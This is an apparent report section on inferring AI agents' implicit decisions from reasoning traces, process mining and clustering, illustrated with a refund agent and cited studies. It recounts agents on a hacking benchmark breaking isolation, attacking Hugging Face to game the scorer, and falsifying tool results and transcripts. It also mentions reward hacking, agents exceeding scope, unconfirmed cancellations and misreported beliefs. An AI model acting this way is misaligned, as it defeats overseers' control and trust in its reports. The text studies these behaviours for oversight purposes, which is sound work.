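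The agent also had plenty of time to leave traces of the decision, since the plan took shape at entry 64 of the session and the compaction came at entry 334. In the refund run, by contrast, only the payment and a final message follow the choice of amount, so later behavior would reveal very little about why the agent chose 12 euros.

Even when the full reasoning is visible, it can be hard to tell a decision from a passing thought. In six of the 15 runs without compaction, the reasoning contained the same kinds of doubt that preceded abandoning the plan in other runs, such as concern that the hook would be fragile, but the model went ahead with the plan. An analyst who recorded each doubt as a decision would have misread those six runs. In another run, the model rediscovered the hook and described it in its reasoning as "the real fix", but then built something else.

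The summaries also led agents to misreport where their beliefs came from. The summarizer could not see the earlier reasoning, and 26 of its 35 summaries flatly stated that the copy function was out of reach. Several agents then treated this as something they had established themselves; one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no public way to intercept the copying existed. In fact the agent had concluded before compaction that the plan would work. It isn't even certain that the summary's verdict caused these agents to give up, because how negative a summary was showed no clear link with the outcome in the Qwen runs. (All the summaries were negative to some degree, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect.)

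### Motives in 1,300 transcripts

A larger attempt to infer agents' reasons from their written reasoning followed a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark when about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, began exchanging messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so joining it was misconduct rather than a choice their instructions had left open, but inferring why they joined poses the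 same problem.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary with the same title that this motive appeared most often in their reasoning. Others included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting resources the agents could share.

The case for this motive is fairly strong because evidence beyond the agents' written reasoning also supports it. Many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so searching for legitimate solutions was less useful to them. In the days before the attack, most of the activity on their message board was devoted to finding ways to fool the evaluation.

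The reasoning revealed a false belief that would have been hard to guess from the actions. Many agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly, but OpenAI had not implemented any such check. Without knowing about this belief, an investigator might have concluded that the agents were trying to hide from people. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim in manipulating transcripts was always to fool the scorer.

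METR is cautious, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. The investigators had six days on site and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their data lacked a small part of the activity, and at least 96 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified. The results also depended heavily on how the investigators framed a question. A narrow search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches gave about 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

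METR also could not query the main model behind the attack, so it could not test the proposed motive directly. One such test would have been to tell the model that scoring did not depend on how agents got their answers, then see whether it still joined the attack.

There is some reason to trust the reasoning in this case, because the agents showed little interest in manipulating it even while they tried to falsify other parts of the record. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. That would fit what happened at Google when a penalty did reach the reasoning. Still, the absence of a motive from the reasoning is weaker evidence than its presence. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but a search for written signs of deception would miss an agent that deceived people without writing about it.

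### Finding candidates

Written reasoning is therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for. METR (2025) used simple monitoring of models' reasoning to detect and catalog reward hacking in its own evaluations. Such a catalog is useful even if it is incomplete, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often models hack, since nobody would know how many hacks went unmentioned in the reasoning.

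Anthropic researchers looking for covert sabotage by models used the models' written reasoning as one kind of evidence among several. They wanted to know whether a model had missed the harm in an action or had recognized it and gone ahead, because the two cases call for different safeguards. They treated the reasoning with caution because it may not be faithful, and also considered which alternatives were available and how the behavior changed in similar runs or when they removed parts of the setup.

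The shop could do something similar with its refunds. Suppose the agent handles a hundred late orders on which the customer has already received a credit, and in three of them it writes that it is unsure whether to deduct the credit. Those three lines are enough to identify the question. The shop can then check the amounts in all hundred runs, including the 97 in which the agent wrote nothing about it, to see whether the agent deducted the credit each time. To find out whether the written doubt had anything to do with the amount, the shop would have to change the credit in the order record and run the agent again.

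## What can process mining find in agent logs?

Process mining combines the logged actions from many runs of a task into a flowchart. Companies have long used it to find out how their staff actually handle loans or insurance claims, which may differ from the official procedure. It can also compare a hundred runs of an agent handling refunds, even if the agent wrote nothing about its choices. Each split in the flowchart, where some runs did one thing and some did another, is a candidate for an implicit decision.

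### From traces to a flowchart

The input is an event log, a table with one row per event. Each row needs at least a run identifier, an activity name and a time. To make one from agent traces, someone has to choose which lines count as events and what to call them. The simplest option is to keep only the tool calls and use the tools' names. For the refund task it makes sense to add the name of the document, so that opening one policy and opening the other count as different activities. The run from the first section then becomes (with invented times):

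| Run | Activity | Time | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order | 10:02:11 | total = 120, earlier credit = 5 |
| 1 | Search documents | 10:02:14 | first result = "Delivery Terms" |
| 1 | Open "Delivery Terms" | 10:02:19 | |
| 1 | Issue refund | 10:02:26 | amount = 12 |

Suppose the shop has logs of 100 such runs, all for late orders for which the customer had already received a credit. In every run, the agent starts by looking up the order and searching the documents. It then follows one of four sequences, or "variants".

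| Activities after the search | Runs |
|---|---|
| Open "Delivery Terms", issue refund | 62 |
| Open "Customer Promise", issue refund | 26 |
| Open "Delivery Terms", open "Customer Promise", issue refund | 8 |
| Open "Delivery Terms", open "Customer Promise", ask supervisor, issue refund | 4 |

The next step is to count how often each activity comes directly after each other one.

| Activity | Followed directly by | Count |
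|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Search documents | 100 |
| Search documents | Open "Delivery Terms" | 74 |
| Search documents | Open "Customer Promise" | 26 |
| Open "Delivery Terms" | Issue refund | 62 |
| Open "Delivery Terms" | Open "Customer Promise" | 12 |
| Open "Customer Promise" | Issue refund | 34 |
| Open "Customer Promise" | Ask supervisor | 4 |
| Ask supervisor | Issue refund | 4 |

These counts form a directly-follows graph when drawn with a box for each activity and an arrow for each row. Most commercial process mining tools start from such a graph, according to van der Aalst in *Foundations of Process Discovery*. Here, the boxes for the search and the two documents each have two outgoing arrows. More elaborate models mark such splits with a symbol called a gateway, which also shows the type of split. A run takes only one branch at an exclusive ("XOR") gateway, but takes both,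 in any order, at a parallel gateway. The distinction matters because if half the runs had searched the documents before looking up the order, the plain graph would show a split at the start even though every run did both.

The plain graph also discards most of a run's history. All four runs that asked the supervisor had read both documents, which suggests that the agent had noticed the conflict. But the graph only records that "ask supervisor" sometimes follows "Customer Promise", so it also allows an agent to ask after reading that document alone. Van der Aalst lists this among the weaknesses of directly-follows graphs, which can be complicated and still "underfit", meaning they permit routes that no run took. An interesting split is therefore worth checking against the list of variants.

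### Looking for the rule behind a split

The graph shows that the agent opened "Customer Promise" first in 26 runs, but not why. Decision mining tries to find the reason in the logged data. *Decision Mining in ProM* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006) treats each split in the graph as a prediction problem. Every run that reached the split is a training example, the branch it took is the thing to predict, and any data logged before the split can help predict it. The paper fits a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the logged data, to these examples. In its insurance example, the tree recovered the rule that a claim got a full check if the amount was above 500 and the policy was "normal", and a simpler check otherwise.

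For the refund runs, suppose the search tool listed "Customer Promise" first in 28 cases. The agent opened it first in 25 of those 28 runs, and in only one of the other 72. A common way to choose the tests in a tree is to measure the uncertainty about the branch by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that took branch $i$. Before any test, with shares of 74% and 26%, the entropy is 0.83 bits. After splitting the runs by which document the search listed first, the weighted average falls to 0.21 bits. This single test predicts the branch correctly in 96 of the 100 runs, compared with 74 for always guessing "Delivery Terms".

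A branch this predictable suggests that the agent follows an unwritten rule, in this case to open whatever comes first. Nobody at the shop decided that the order of search results should determine how much customers receive. (The rule could also be a written one that the analyst has overlooked, so it is still necessary to check the specification.)

If nothing in the log predicts the branch, the model may have chosen by chance, or the cause may be missing from the log. In *Decision Discovery in Business Processes*, de Leoni and Mannhardt note that human staff's decisions can also depend on circumstances that no system records. For an agent, the missing cause might be a change to the system prompt or a sentence in a document whose text was not logged. The method in *Discovery and Simulation of Data-Aware Business Processes* (2024) stores the observed frequency of each branch along with any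 rule it finds. Those frequencies are a reasonable description of an agent that picks one document three times in four for no visible reason.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a decision tree has found the real rule. *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2021) simulated 2,000 workpieces that passed inspection if three measurements lay within the tolerances for that piece. An ordinary decision tree predicted the verdicts with 100% accuracy but contained none of the six conditions in the true rule. It had learned fixed cutoffs that happened to separate good pieces from bad ones in this dataset, and would fail if the tolerances changed. On real data about travel expenses, a rule that seemed meaningless to the researchers was 100% accurate, while the sensible one (the traveler declared more than the approved budget)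 was 83% accurate.

On a third dataset, about loans, all three methods that Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma compared reached 70% to 73% accuracy, mostly with conditions that made little sense. They suggest that the log may not have contained the deciding factor, for instance an offer from another bank. They advise treating mined rules as candidates and asking someone who knows the process. With an agent there may be no such person, but the shop can reverse the search results and run the same case again, which a bank can't easily do with its customers.

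### A calculator run 290 times

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied process mining to a small calculator program made of three AI agents. A "manager" delegates work to a "decomposer", which breaks expressions with parentheses into steps, and a "calculator", which does the arithmetic by calling tools. All three agents used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran the program 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5.

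They combined the traces into one event log and named each activity after both the agent and the tool. This distinguished additions by the manager from additions by the calculator, and they would have missed the main finding without that distinction. They then drew two flowcharts. One showed the order and frequency of the calls. The other showed which calls depended on which, as inferred from their times, and marked the gateways.

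Some of the behavior was unexpected. The calculator agent occasionally called the tool for parentheses because the model had added parentheses to a formula that has none. In most runs, the manager also did arithmetic itself instead of delegating it. This was a breach of instructions rather than an implicit decision, since the manager's stated goal included the awkward but clear enough phrase "not allowed to call tools only to delegate work".

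Fournier and colleagues wanted to distinguish splits the developer intended, which they call "decision points", from unintended ones, which they call "variation points". (Their sense of "decision point" is narrower than the one this report usually uses, and most implicit decisions would be variation points in their terms.) To classify a split, they described it in a sentence and asked Llama 3.3 to find a passage in the program's specification that was equivalent to the sentence, implied it or followed from it.

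Fournier and colleagues tried this on one gateway, where either the calculator agent or the manager did the addition after the calculator agent had divided. The model's output classified this split as implied by the instruction to multiply first, then divide, then add and finally subtract. That instruction explains why an addition comes next, but not why two different agents perform it. The output even noted that the passage did not mention the agents, yet still counted it as a match. It did not cite the sentence that forbade the manager to use tools, which is much more directly relevant to the split. Fournier and colleagues noticed the problem, but a developer who trusted the verdict would have classified the split as intended.

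Repairing the program took two rounds. The first gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but the manager still called tools. The second tightened the wording of the task and the manager's description, and after that only the calculator agent called tools.

This demonstration used one formula and examined one gateway in detail, so it provides little evidence of how often the method works. Every run had the same input, so the differences must have arisen during the runs. A log from ordinary use would contain many different tasks, so a split could reflect a difference between tasks instead.

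### How many runs it takes

A flowchart only shows the branches that some run has taken, and the percentages on rare branches can be quite inaccurate. Fournier and colleagues give a formula for each problem. To estimate the share $p$ of runs that take a branch to within a margin of error $E$, one needs about

$$n = \frac{Z^2\, p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

runs through the gateway, where $Z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the gateway between the calculator agent and the manager, a margin of five percentage points required about 157 runs. They had 122, which gave a margin of 5.66 points. (A requirement of 157 corresponds to a split of roughly 88% to 12%. An even split would need about 385.)

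The other formula concerns branches that nobody has seen yet. If a branch has a true frequency of $p$, each run misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident of seeing it at least once, one needs

$$(1-p)^n < 0.05$$

For a 1% branch, that means more than 298 passes through the gateway. Only 122 of the 290 runs had passed through it, so the missing 176 passes would have taken about 418 more runs of the whole program. Fournier and colleagues decided that their precision was good enough for a toy example.

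Finding a rare branch takes even more runs when the gateway is late in the process, because fewer runs reach it. In the refund log, 38 of 100 runs opened "Customer Promise". To be equally sure of catching a 1% branch after that point, the shop would need almost 800 runs. Such a branch could be worth finding, especially if the agent pays the refund twice there. At ten thousand refunds a year, 38% of which reach that gateway, it would affect about 38 customers.

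Seeing every branch in the whole graph takes more runs again. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, derive a bound for this. Suppose the graph has $r$ arrows, each of which appears in a run with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The chance that at least one is still missing after $N$ runs is at most $r(1-p_{\min})^N$, because the probability that any of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. It follows that

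$$N \geq \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

runs are enough to keep the chance of a missing arrow below $\delta$. For a coding agent with 51 arrows, a minimum frequency of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 693 runs. The bound assumes independent runs. Cho and colleagues estimate that the similarity between real runs raises the requirement by about 11% on average.

Even a branch that appears in the log may be missing from the flowchart. De Leoni and Mannhardt note that discovery algorithms often discard rare paths as noise, although these can be the paths analysts care about most, for example when looking for fraud. Cho and colleagues' procedure drops any arrow that occurs exactly once, unless it is the only way onward. If a single run in the shop's log had issued a refund without opening either document, the chart would not show that this had happened.

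### What newer tools add

Recovering decisions is not yet a standard use of agent logs. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) groups existing techniques by whether they detect anomalies, diagnose failures, assess execution or assess trustworthiness. Work from 2026 with these aims still helps with recovering decisions, because it shows what the flowcharts of real agents look like.

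Cho and colleagues turned traces from twelve public datasets into finite-state machines, which consist of a set of states and rules for moving between them. They arranged the runs in a tree, where runs share a path until their activities differ. They then merged all the points reached by the same activity, so that "just searched" became one state regardless of what came before it. The result is essentially a directly-follows graph. The machines had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs held back for testing. So agents whose traces run to hundreds of steps may still move among only a few dozen kinds of activity.

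The models also resembled one another. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, Cho and colleagues built one machine from the runs of four models, and it could follow every step of each model's runs. This is partly by construction, since the machine contains the transitions of all four. Separate machines for the four models are better evidence of the resemblance, because they shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the possible routes more than the model does. If so, two models' implicit decisions would differ mostly in how often they take each route and in what they write into the calls.

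Whether the machine could follow a run predicted failure only about as well as chance, because failed runs mostly use the same arrows as successful ones. Prediction improved a great deal when Cho and colleagues used the probability of each step, along with features such as message length and the error rate in each state. On the best dataset, the score then reached 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, an improbable step is not necessarily a bad one. The least probable step in the refund log is asking the supervisor, which may well be the best step the agent took.

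*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), from the software company SAP, presents a log format with separate event types for user prompts, model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents. The format stores the tool's arguments, the cost and any available reasoning as extra data, and existing process mining software can read it. The team tested it on a simulated coffee shop with four agents, for which 18 practitioners generated 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures.

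Comparing variants in the coffee shop showed a choice that would be easy to overlook in a single trace. For similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drinks in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. All 17 orders were completed. Vu and colleagues also used conformance checking, which compares each run with a model of how the process should go, and found that the order agent had left out the step that calculates the total. Conformance checking can find a missing step even if every run omits it, but only if someone has specified that step. It therefore usually finds deviations from a specification rather than gaps in the specification itself.

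Process mining doesn't require an existing log if one can talk to the agent. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that holds 12 to 16 short conversations with a customer service agent, has a language model label each turn, and draws a directly-follows graph from the labels. One graph of an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 transitions. At each activity, the tool then tries to make the agent do something different, such as cancel a booking before the customer has confirmed.

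Lin and colleagues ran at most 50 such tests on each of four agents and covered, on average, between 38.8 and 46.0 distinct checkpoints per agent. In one test, the airline agent cancelled an 8,872-dollar booking without asking for confirmation. A language model that saw the same conversations without a graph covered between 0.6 and 9.6 fewer checkpoints per agent, so the graph accounts for only part of the coverage. The agents had written policies, and the faults were mostly breaches of them. But the approach addresses a weakness of mining by searching for branches that no recorded run has taken.

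### What the names hide

All these methods depend on the names chosen for the activities. With tool names alone, the shop's chart would not have shown the split between the two policies. Cho and colleagues tried several levels of detail and found that the machines fit the runs almost perfectly at every level. This is reassuring for their purposes, but it also means that a good fit doesn't show that the names preserve the choices that matter.

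*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) reports this problem in real traces. It describes a program that turns repeated agent runs into a fixed workflow. In one task, the agent had to apply a list of songs to a Spotify playlist. An earlier processing step had merged "show playlist", "add song" and "remove song" into a single activity, so the traces no longer showed whether the agent had added or removed the songs. The program sensibly refused to produce a workflow.

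Choices of a value, such as a refund amount, are even harder to find. The refund log has no split for whether the agent deducted the 5 euros, because "issue refund" follows in either case. Adding the amount to the activity name would help if every order cost 120 euros. But order prices normally vary, so almost every refund would get its own name, and the chart would break up into dozens of boxes with one run each.

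Keeping the amount as extra data and looking for a formula works better. De Leoni and Mannhardt describe extensions of decision mining that relate one logged value to others. In their loan example, interest is between 10% and 15% of the amount for large loans and between 15% and 20% for smaller ones. A similar analysis of the refunds could find that some equal 10% of the order's value and others equal that 10% minus the earlier credit, but only if the log contains the credit. The credit is easy to lose because it may come from an earlier complaint by the same customer, which is a different run. Goossens, De Smedt and Vanthienen (2024), in *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data*, warn that a log organized around a single kind of case can lose such links and make a decision impossible to recover.

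Names can also change while the agent is in use. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) observes that methods for mining business processes assume a mostly fixed set of activities, while agents can gain and lose tools during deployment. For instance, Claude Code's one-day switch to a search tool might have appeared in that week's logs as a split, when the difference was really between releases. If the logs included the release number, a decision tree could use it to explain the split.

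Process mining can detect that a run omitted a step only if another run included it. Four runs asked the supervisor, so we can see that the other 96 did not. De Leoni and Mannhardt describe how to include such omissions in decision mining by adding an invisible "skip" activity wherever a run bypasses a step, so that the decision tree can be trained to predict when runs skip it. If no run had asked, the chart would have no box for the question, and there would be no step to mark as skipped. Likewise, if the agent makes a choice the same way every time, such as always opening "Delivery Terms", the chart shows no alternative.

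### Splits that make no difference

Process mining finds places where runs differ, but many of these differences are harmless, and some are only differences in order. El Yadouni and Li examined 3,350 travel-planning dialogues for which they knew which tool calls used the results of earlier ones. A simple rule that linked each call to the next was right only 58% of the time. The other pairs were adjacent only because the calls had to happen in some order. A stricter rule, which accepted a link only if the later call contained a value traceable to the earlier one, was right 93% of the time and found 94% of the true dependencies. The comparison somewhat favors the stricter rule, because it had information about shared values that the simple rule lacked. Such a rule could remove many trivial splits from a chart before anyone reviews them.

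Other splits are real alternatives that can lead to the same result. In another of El Yadouni and Li's tasks, an agent had to request money through the payment app Venmo. In two recorded runs it found the recipient in Venmo's list of friends, and in a third it used the phone's contacts. The traces did not show what determined the choice, and El Yadouni and Li at first believed that the workflow needed both routes. When they tried each route on all three requests, both worked for two of them, and only the phone's contacts worked for the third. They note that traces record the path an agent took, "not which would have worked".

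*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared 143,209 runs and found that coding agents with nearly the same success rates followed reproducibly different workflows. Individual steps may still have mattered, with gains from some offsetting losses from others. In the calculator study, the gateway that Fournier and colleagues examined most closely probably had no effect on the answer, because the addition tool returns the same sum whichever agent calls it.

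The shop could add outcomes to its log and compare them across branches. Suppose customers complain less often after the agent has followed "Customer Promise". The higher refund may be the reason, but if the search tool lists that document first mainly for orders from one country, the reason may instead be that customers there complain less. A decision tree that included the country could reveal its overlap with the branch, but it could not separate the two explanations if nearly all orders from that country took the same branch. To separate them, the shop would have to restore runs to the point just after the search and make the agent open the other document.

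## What can clustering runs and steps find?

Process mining needs someone to name the activities first, and a badly chosen name can hide a choice. In clustering, an algorithm groups similar runs or steps, and a person or a language model names the groups afterwards. This can reveal differences nobody thought to look for, and the groups often predict whether a run will succeed. However, clustering tends to miss rare choices and choices about what value to use, and it can't show that a choice affected the outcome.

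### From text to groups

Clustering starts by turning each run or step into a list of numbers. The numbers can be features that the analyst defines, such as the number of steps in a run or the share of steps that ended in an error. They can also be a text embedding, which a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The queries "late delivery compensation" and "what do we owe for a delayed parcel" share no words, but their embeddings should be close together.

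An algorithm then groups the items. With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centers, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every item ends up in a group, however badly it fits. HDBSCAN, another common algorithm, forms groups where many items lie close together. It determines the number of groups from the data and leaves isolated items unassigned.

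Finally, a language model usually reads a few items from each group and writes a label. A label based on three examples may fit most of a group but miss a minority in which the agent did something else. The model could also sort all the steps itself, but that takes much more compute.

### Clustering whole runs

Clustering whole runs mostly reveals styles of work. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 64,380 software-repair runs by 126 combinations of a model and a harness. They summarized each combination by 16 features and used k-means to sort the combinations into five types. Agents of the "compact-linear" type typically finished in 10 turns, while "long-exploratory" agents took 44 and kept exploring throughout.

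Four types scored slightly better than five on a standard measure of how well groups separate, but Ma and colleagues chose five because four would have merged agents that locate the fault before editing with agents that alternate between editing and testing. Success rates ranged from 42.1% to 57.6% across the five types. But a type describes an agent's habits over hundreds of runs, so it can't identify a step where the agent could have acted differently.

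In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 27,803 runs from 80 models, sampled from the 345,667 they had collected. They started with 318 features and kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. They then used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together rather than grouping runs, to reduce these to six traits, including "planful", "talkative" and "absolutist". The filter suits a study of models' personalities, but it would remove much of the evidence for forks, which are questions that different runs of the same task answered differently.

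Clustering only the final answers can reveal a fork more directly. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) gave an access-control agent the rule "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." They asked it 100 times whether to admit Trudy, who was authorized but untrusted. The rule could mean rejecting only users who are both unauthorized and untrusted, or users who are either. In the 98 valid runs, k-means on the embedded answers found one cluster of 58 answers labeled "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted", one of 37 refusals, and three clusters with a single answer each.

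This is an implicit decision with an obvious consequence. The clusters show roughly how often the agent made each choice, but not which reading is right. David and colleagues expected a rejection, but the user who judged the clusters preferred the one labeled "Allow unless both". A decision tree trained to explain the clusters added little, because its most informative feature was the way the agent refused, which mostly restates the answer.

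### Steps as shared states

Finding where in a run a choice occurred requires clustering steps. The analyst pools the steps from many runs of one task and groups similar ones into shared "states", so each run becomes a path through them. A candidate decision is a state after which the paths split and the branches have different success rates. This resembles looking for gateways in a process model, except that the nodes are groups of similar steps.

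Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGraph*, did this for 7,329 runs of 427 tasks by five models, with about four runs per model on each task. They described each step by a set of keys, such as the tool, the kind of command, the file involved and the kind of result. The similarity of steps $i$ and $j$, with key sets $K_i$ and $K_j$, is

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i \cap K_j} w_k}{\sum_{k \in K_i \cup K_j} w_k}$$

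where the weight $w_k$ is larger for rarer keys. Sharing a particular error in a particular file therefore counts for more than sharing the action "read". The method links two steps if each is among the other's six most similar. It then divides the resulting network into "blocks" of densely linked steps. A "gate" is a step that holds two blocks together, so that removing it would cut the connection.

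Nian and colleagues had two annotators check the results. The annotators judged 84.8% of step pairs from the same block to be similar, compared with 40.2% of pairs from different blocks. Of 100 crossings at gates, 82 showed at least a minor change of strategy or phase, 4.6 times the rate for random consecutive steps.

The 82 crossings that counted as clear changes aren't necessarily decisions. At one of them, the agent had read one script and then opened the main script that calls it, as any competent agent might. The method also doesn't check whether the specification left that choice open.

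In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used embeddings instead of keys. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models, and embedded each action and the response to it. They then used HDBSCAN to group each task's steps into states of at least five steps, and put all unassigned steps into a single outlier state. They wanted to predict success, but their states can also be used to list decisions.

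### An example with counts

Suppose the shop runs order 4417 a hundred times in a test copy of its system, and a supervisor marks each refund as acceptable or not. In every run, the agent looks up the order, searches for a compensation policy and opens one of the two documents. In 30 runs it then searches again, with queries like "does a goodwill credit count" or "deduct earlier partial refund". A log of tool names would show only a second "search documents", but clustering by text would probably put these queries in a separate state.

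TraceGraph scores a state by comparing the runs that visited it with the average run. If $n$ runs visited the state, $c$ of them succeeded, and $\bar{y}$ is the success rate of all runs on the task, the score is

$$s = \frac{c + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n + 1} - \bar{y}$$

The added constants pull the estimate for a rarely visited state towards one half. Here, the supervisor accepted 48 of the 100 refunds.

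| State | Runs that visited it | Refunds accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens "Delivery Terms" | 60 | 12 | −0.28 |
| Opens "Customer Promise" | 40 | 36 | +0.41 |
| Searches for a rule on earlier credits | 30 | 20 | +0.18 |
| Issues refund | 100 | 48 | 0.00 |

The runs contain two candidate decisions. After the first search, 60 runs took one path and 40 took another, and the supervisor accepted 20% of refunds on the first path and 90% on the second. After opening a policy, the agent searched again in 30 runs, and in the other 70 it omitted the second search and paid immediately. The supervisor accepted 67% of refunds with a second search and 40% without one.

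TraceGraph then spreads the scores to neighboring states. It calls the top quarter of the positive states "productive cores" and the worst quarter of the negative ones "traps".

The amount of the refund doesn't appear in the table. "Issue refund, amount = 12" and "issue refund, amount = 7" are almost the same text, so their embeddings would probably fall into one cluster. TraceGraph's keys describe the kind of action and result, not the amount paid. David and colleagues also say their method cannot represent numeric values. These methods would therefore most likely miss a value choice such as whether the agent deducted the 5 euros.

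### How well the states predict success

Gill and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could predict a run's outcome from other runs of the same task. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is chance). Across three benchmarks and three models, the best classifier for each combination of benchmark and model scored between 0.77 and 0.95. Some of these best classifiers used the average embedding of all steps in a run. Among classifiers that used only the clustered states, the best for each combination scored between 0.69 and 0.95.

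The order of the states added little. A classifier that only counted visits to each state did about as well as one that also used pairs of consecutive states, with one clear exception among the nine combinations (0.913 against 0.948). This is a problem for finding decisions, because a good predictor may be relying on symptoms of failure. If failed runs tend to end with an apology, the apology predicts failure well, but the choice that caused the failure came earlier.

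Predictions from unfinished runs are somewhat better evidence that the relevant choice came early. Gill and colleagues trained a model called Precog-RM to predict success from the start of a run and to stop the run when it was confident. On the customer service benchmark τ²-Bench, one setting stopped 45% of runs early and predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those. It saved 20% of all steps, so if the stopped runs were of average length, they ended a little past halfway. But the deciding choice could lie anywhere before that point, and the early steps could be effects of the choice rather than the choice itself.

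In the third benchmark, AgentClinic, a simulated doctor questions patients and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. Prediction was consistently weakest on this benchmark. Gill and colleagues removed the final diagnosis from the data because it would have given away the outcome. They also reran the cases without letting the model order tests. In 62% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, success showed no confirmed drop without tests. The models could often reach a diagnosis from prior knowledge, so their steps gave little indication of which diagnosis they would choose.

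### Using the map to guide recovery

Nian and colleagues also used their traps to intervene in new runs. They ran three models that they hadn't used to build the map on 500 software-repair tasks. A detector compared each step with earlier trap states and could fire once per run, when the agent was about to edit a file or submit its work. When it fired, the researchers saved the agent's workspace and conversation and continued from that point in three ways: without changes, with a higher temperature (which makes the model's choices more varied), and with a note asking the agent to reread the evidence and make one small change.

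The detector fired in 616 runs that the researchers could compare. Without changes, agents solved 40.4% of these. A higher temperature raised this to 43.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points. The note raised it to 42.9%, but the confidence interval for that gain included zero. The note helped Qwen3.6 most, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained more from the higher temperature.

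In one case the note made things worse. GLM-5.1 solved a Django task both without changes and with the higher temperature. After reading the note, it focused on one example and wrote a fix that failed in another situation and broke three passing tests.

The experiment shows that a small change at these points can help a little. It doesn't show that the traps identify the right points, because Nian and colleagues didn't try the same changes at randomly chosen steps, where a higher temperature might also have helped. They also didn't replace the step that set off the detector with a different one, so we don't know whether that step was a mistake.

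### What counts as similar

Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a tool from the company Rival that clusters the steps of many different tasks and scales to millions of steps. In its simplest form it runs k-means on embeddings and has a language model name each cluster. One cluster showed that an agent had repeatedly investigated things outside the target its user had set. The runs had counted as successful, so nobody had noticed. Another cluster contained thousands of steps in which agents worked out the same unchanging fact about the infrastructure from scratch. The agents that exceeded their scope broke an instruction, but looking the fact up again was closer to an implicit decision, since each run could perhaps have relied on a stored answer. (These are anecdotes from users, with no count of what the clusters missed.)

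In a larger test, the clusters depended on how the steps were represented. Four models reviewed 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws and decided whether each warning was real, which produced 10,515 runs. Clustering steps by embedding within each tool grouped them by subject, such as database queries or web forms. Dar used text patterns to group the same steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. An analyst looking for choices would usually prefer to group by behavior, but embeddings may not do this by default.

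Even with the behavioral grouping, the most important choices were hard to see. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning had investigated it almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. Their similarity scores were only 0.022 lower, compared with an average score of 0.58 for two models working on the same warning. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one called the code vulnerable and the other called the warning a false alarm. Like the diagnoses in AgentClinic, these choices depended on how the model judged the evidence and had little effect on the steps it took.

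### Runs that part for trivial reasons

In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5, or token 56 at temperature 0. Clustering is supposed to ignore such small differences in wording, but it can also hide differences that matter. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task that were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, later inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, studied more of the code and succeeded.

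Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to the difference at token 94. But the change of verb was presumably harmless in itself, and the choice of where to search may have mattered more. The failed run also found the correct file, so it could still have succeeded by inserting the code elsewhere. Two runs are too few to show which of these steps caused the opposite outcomes.

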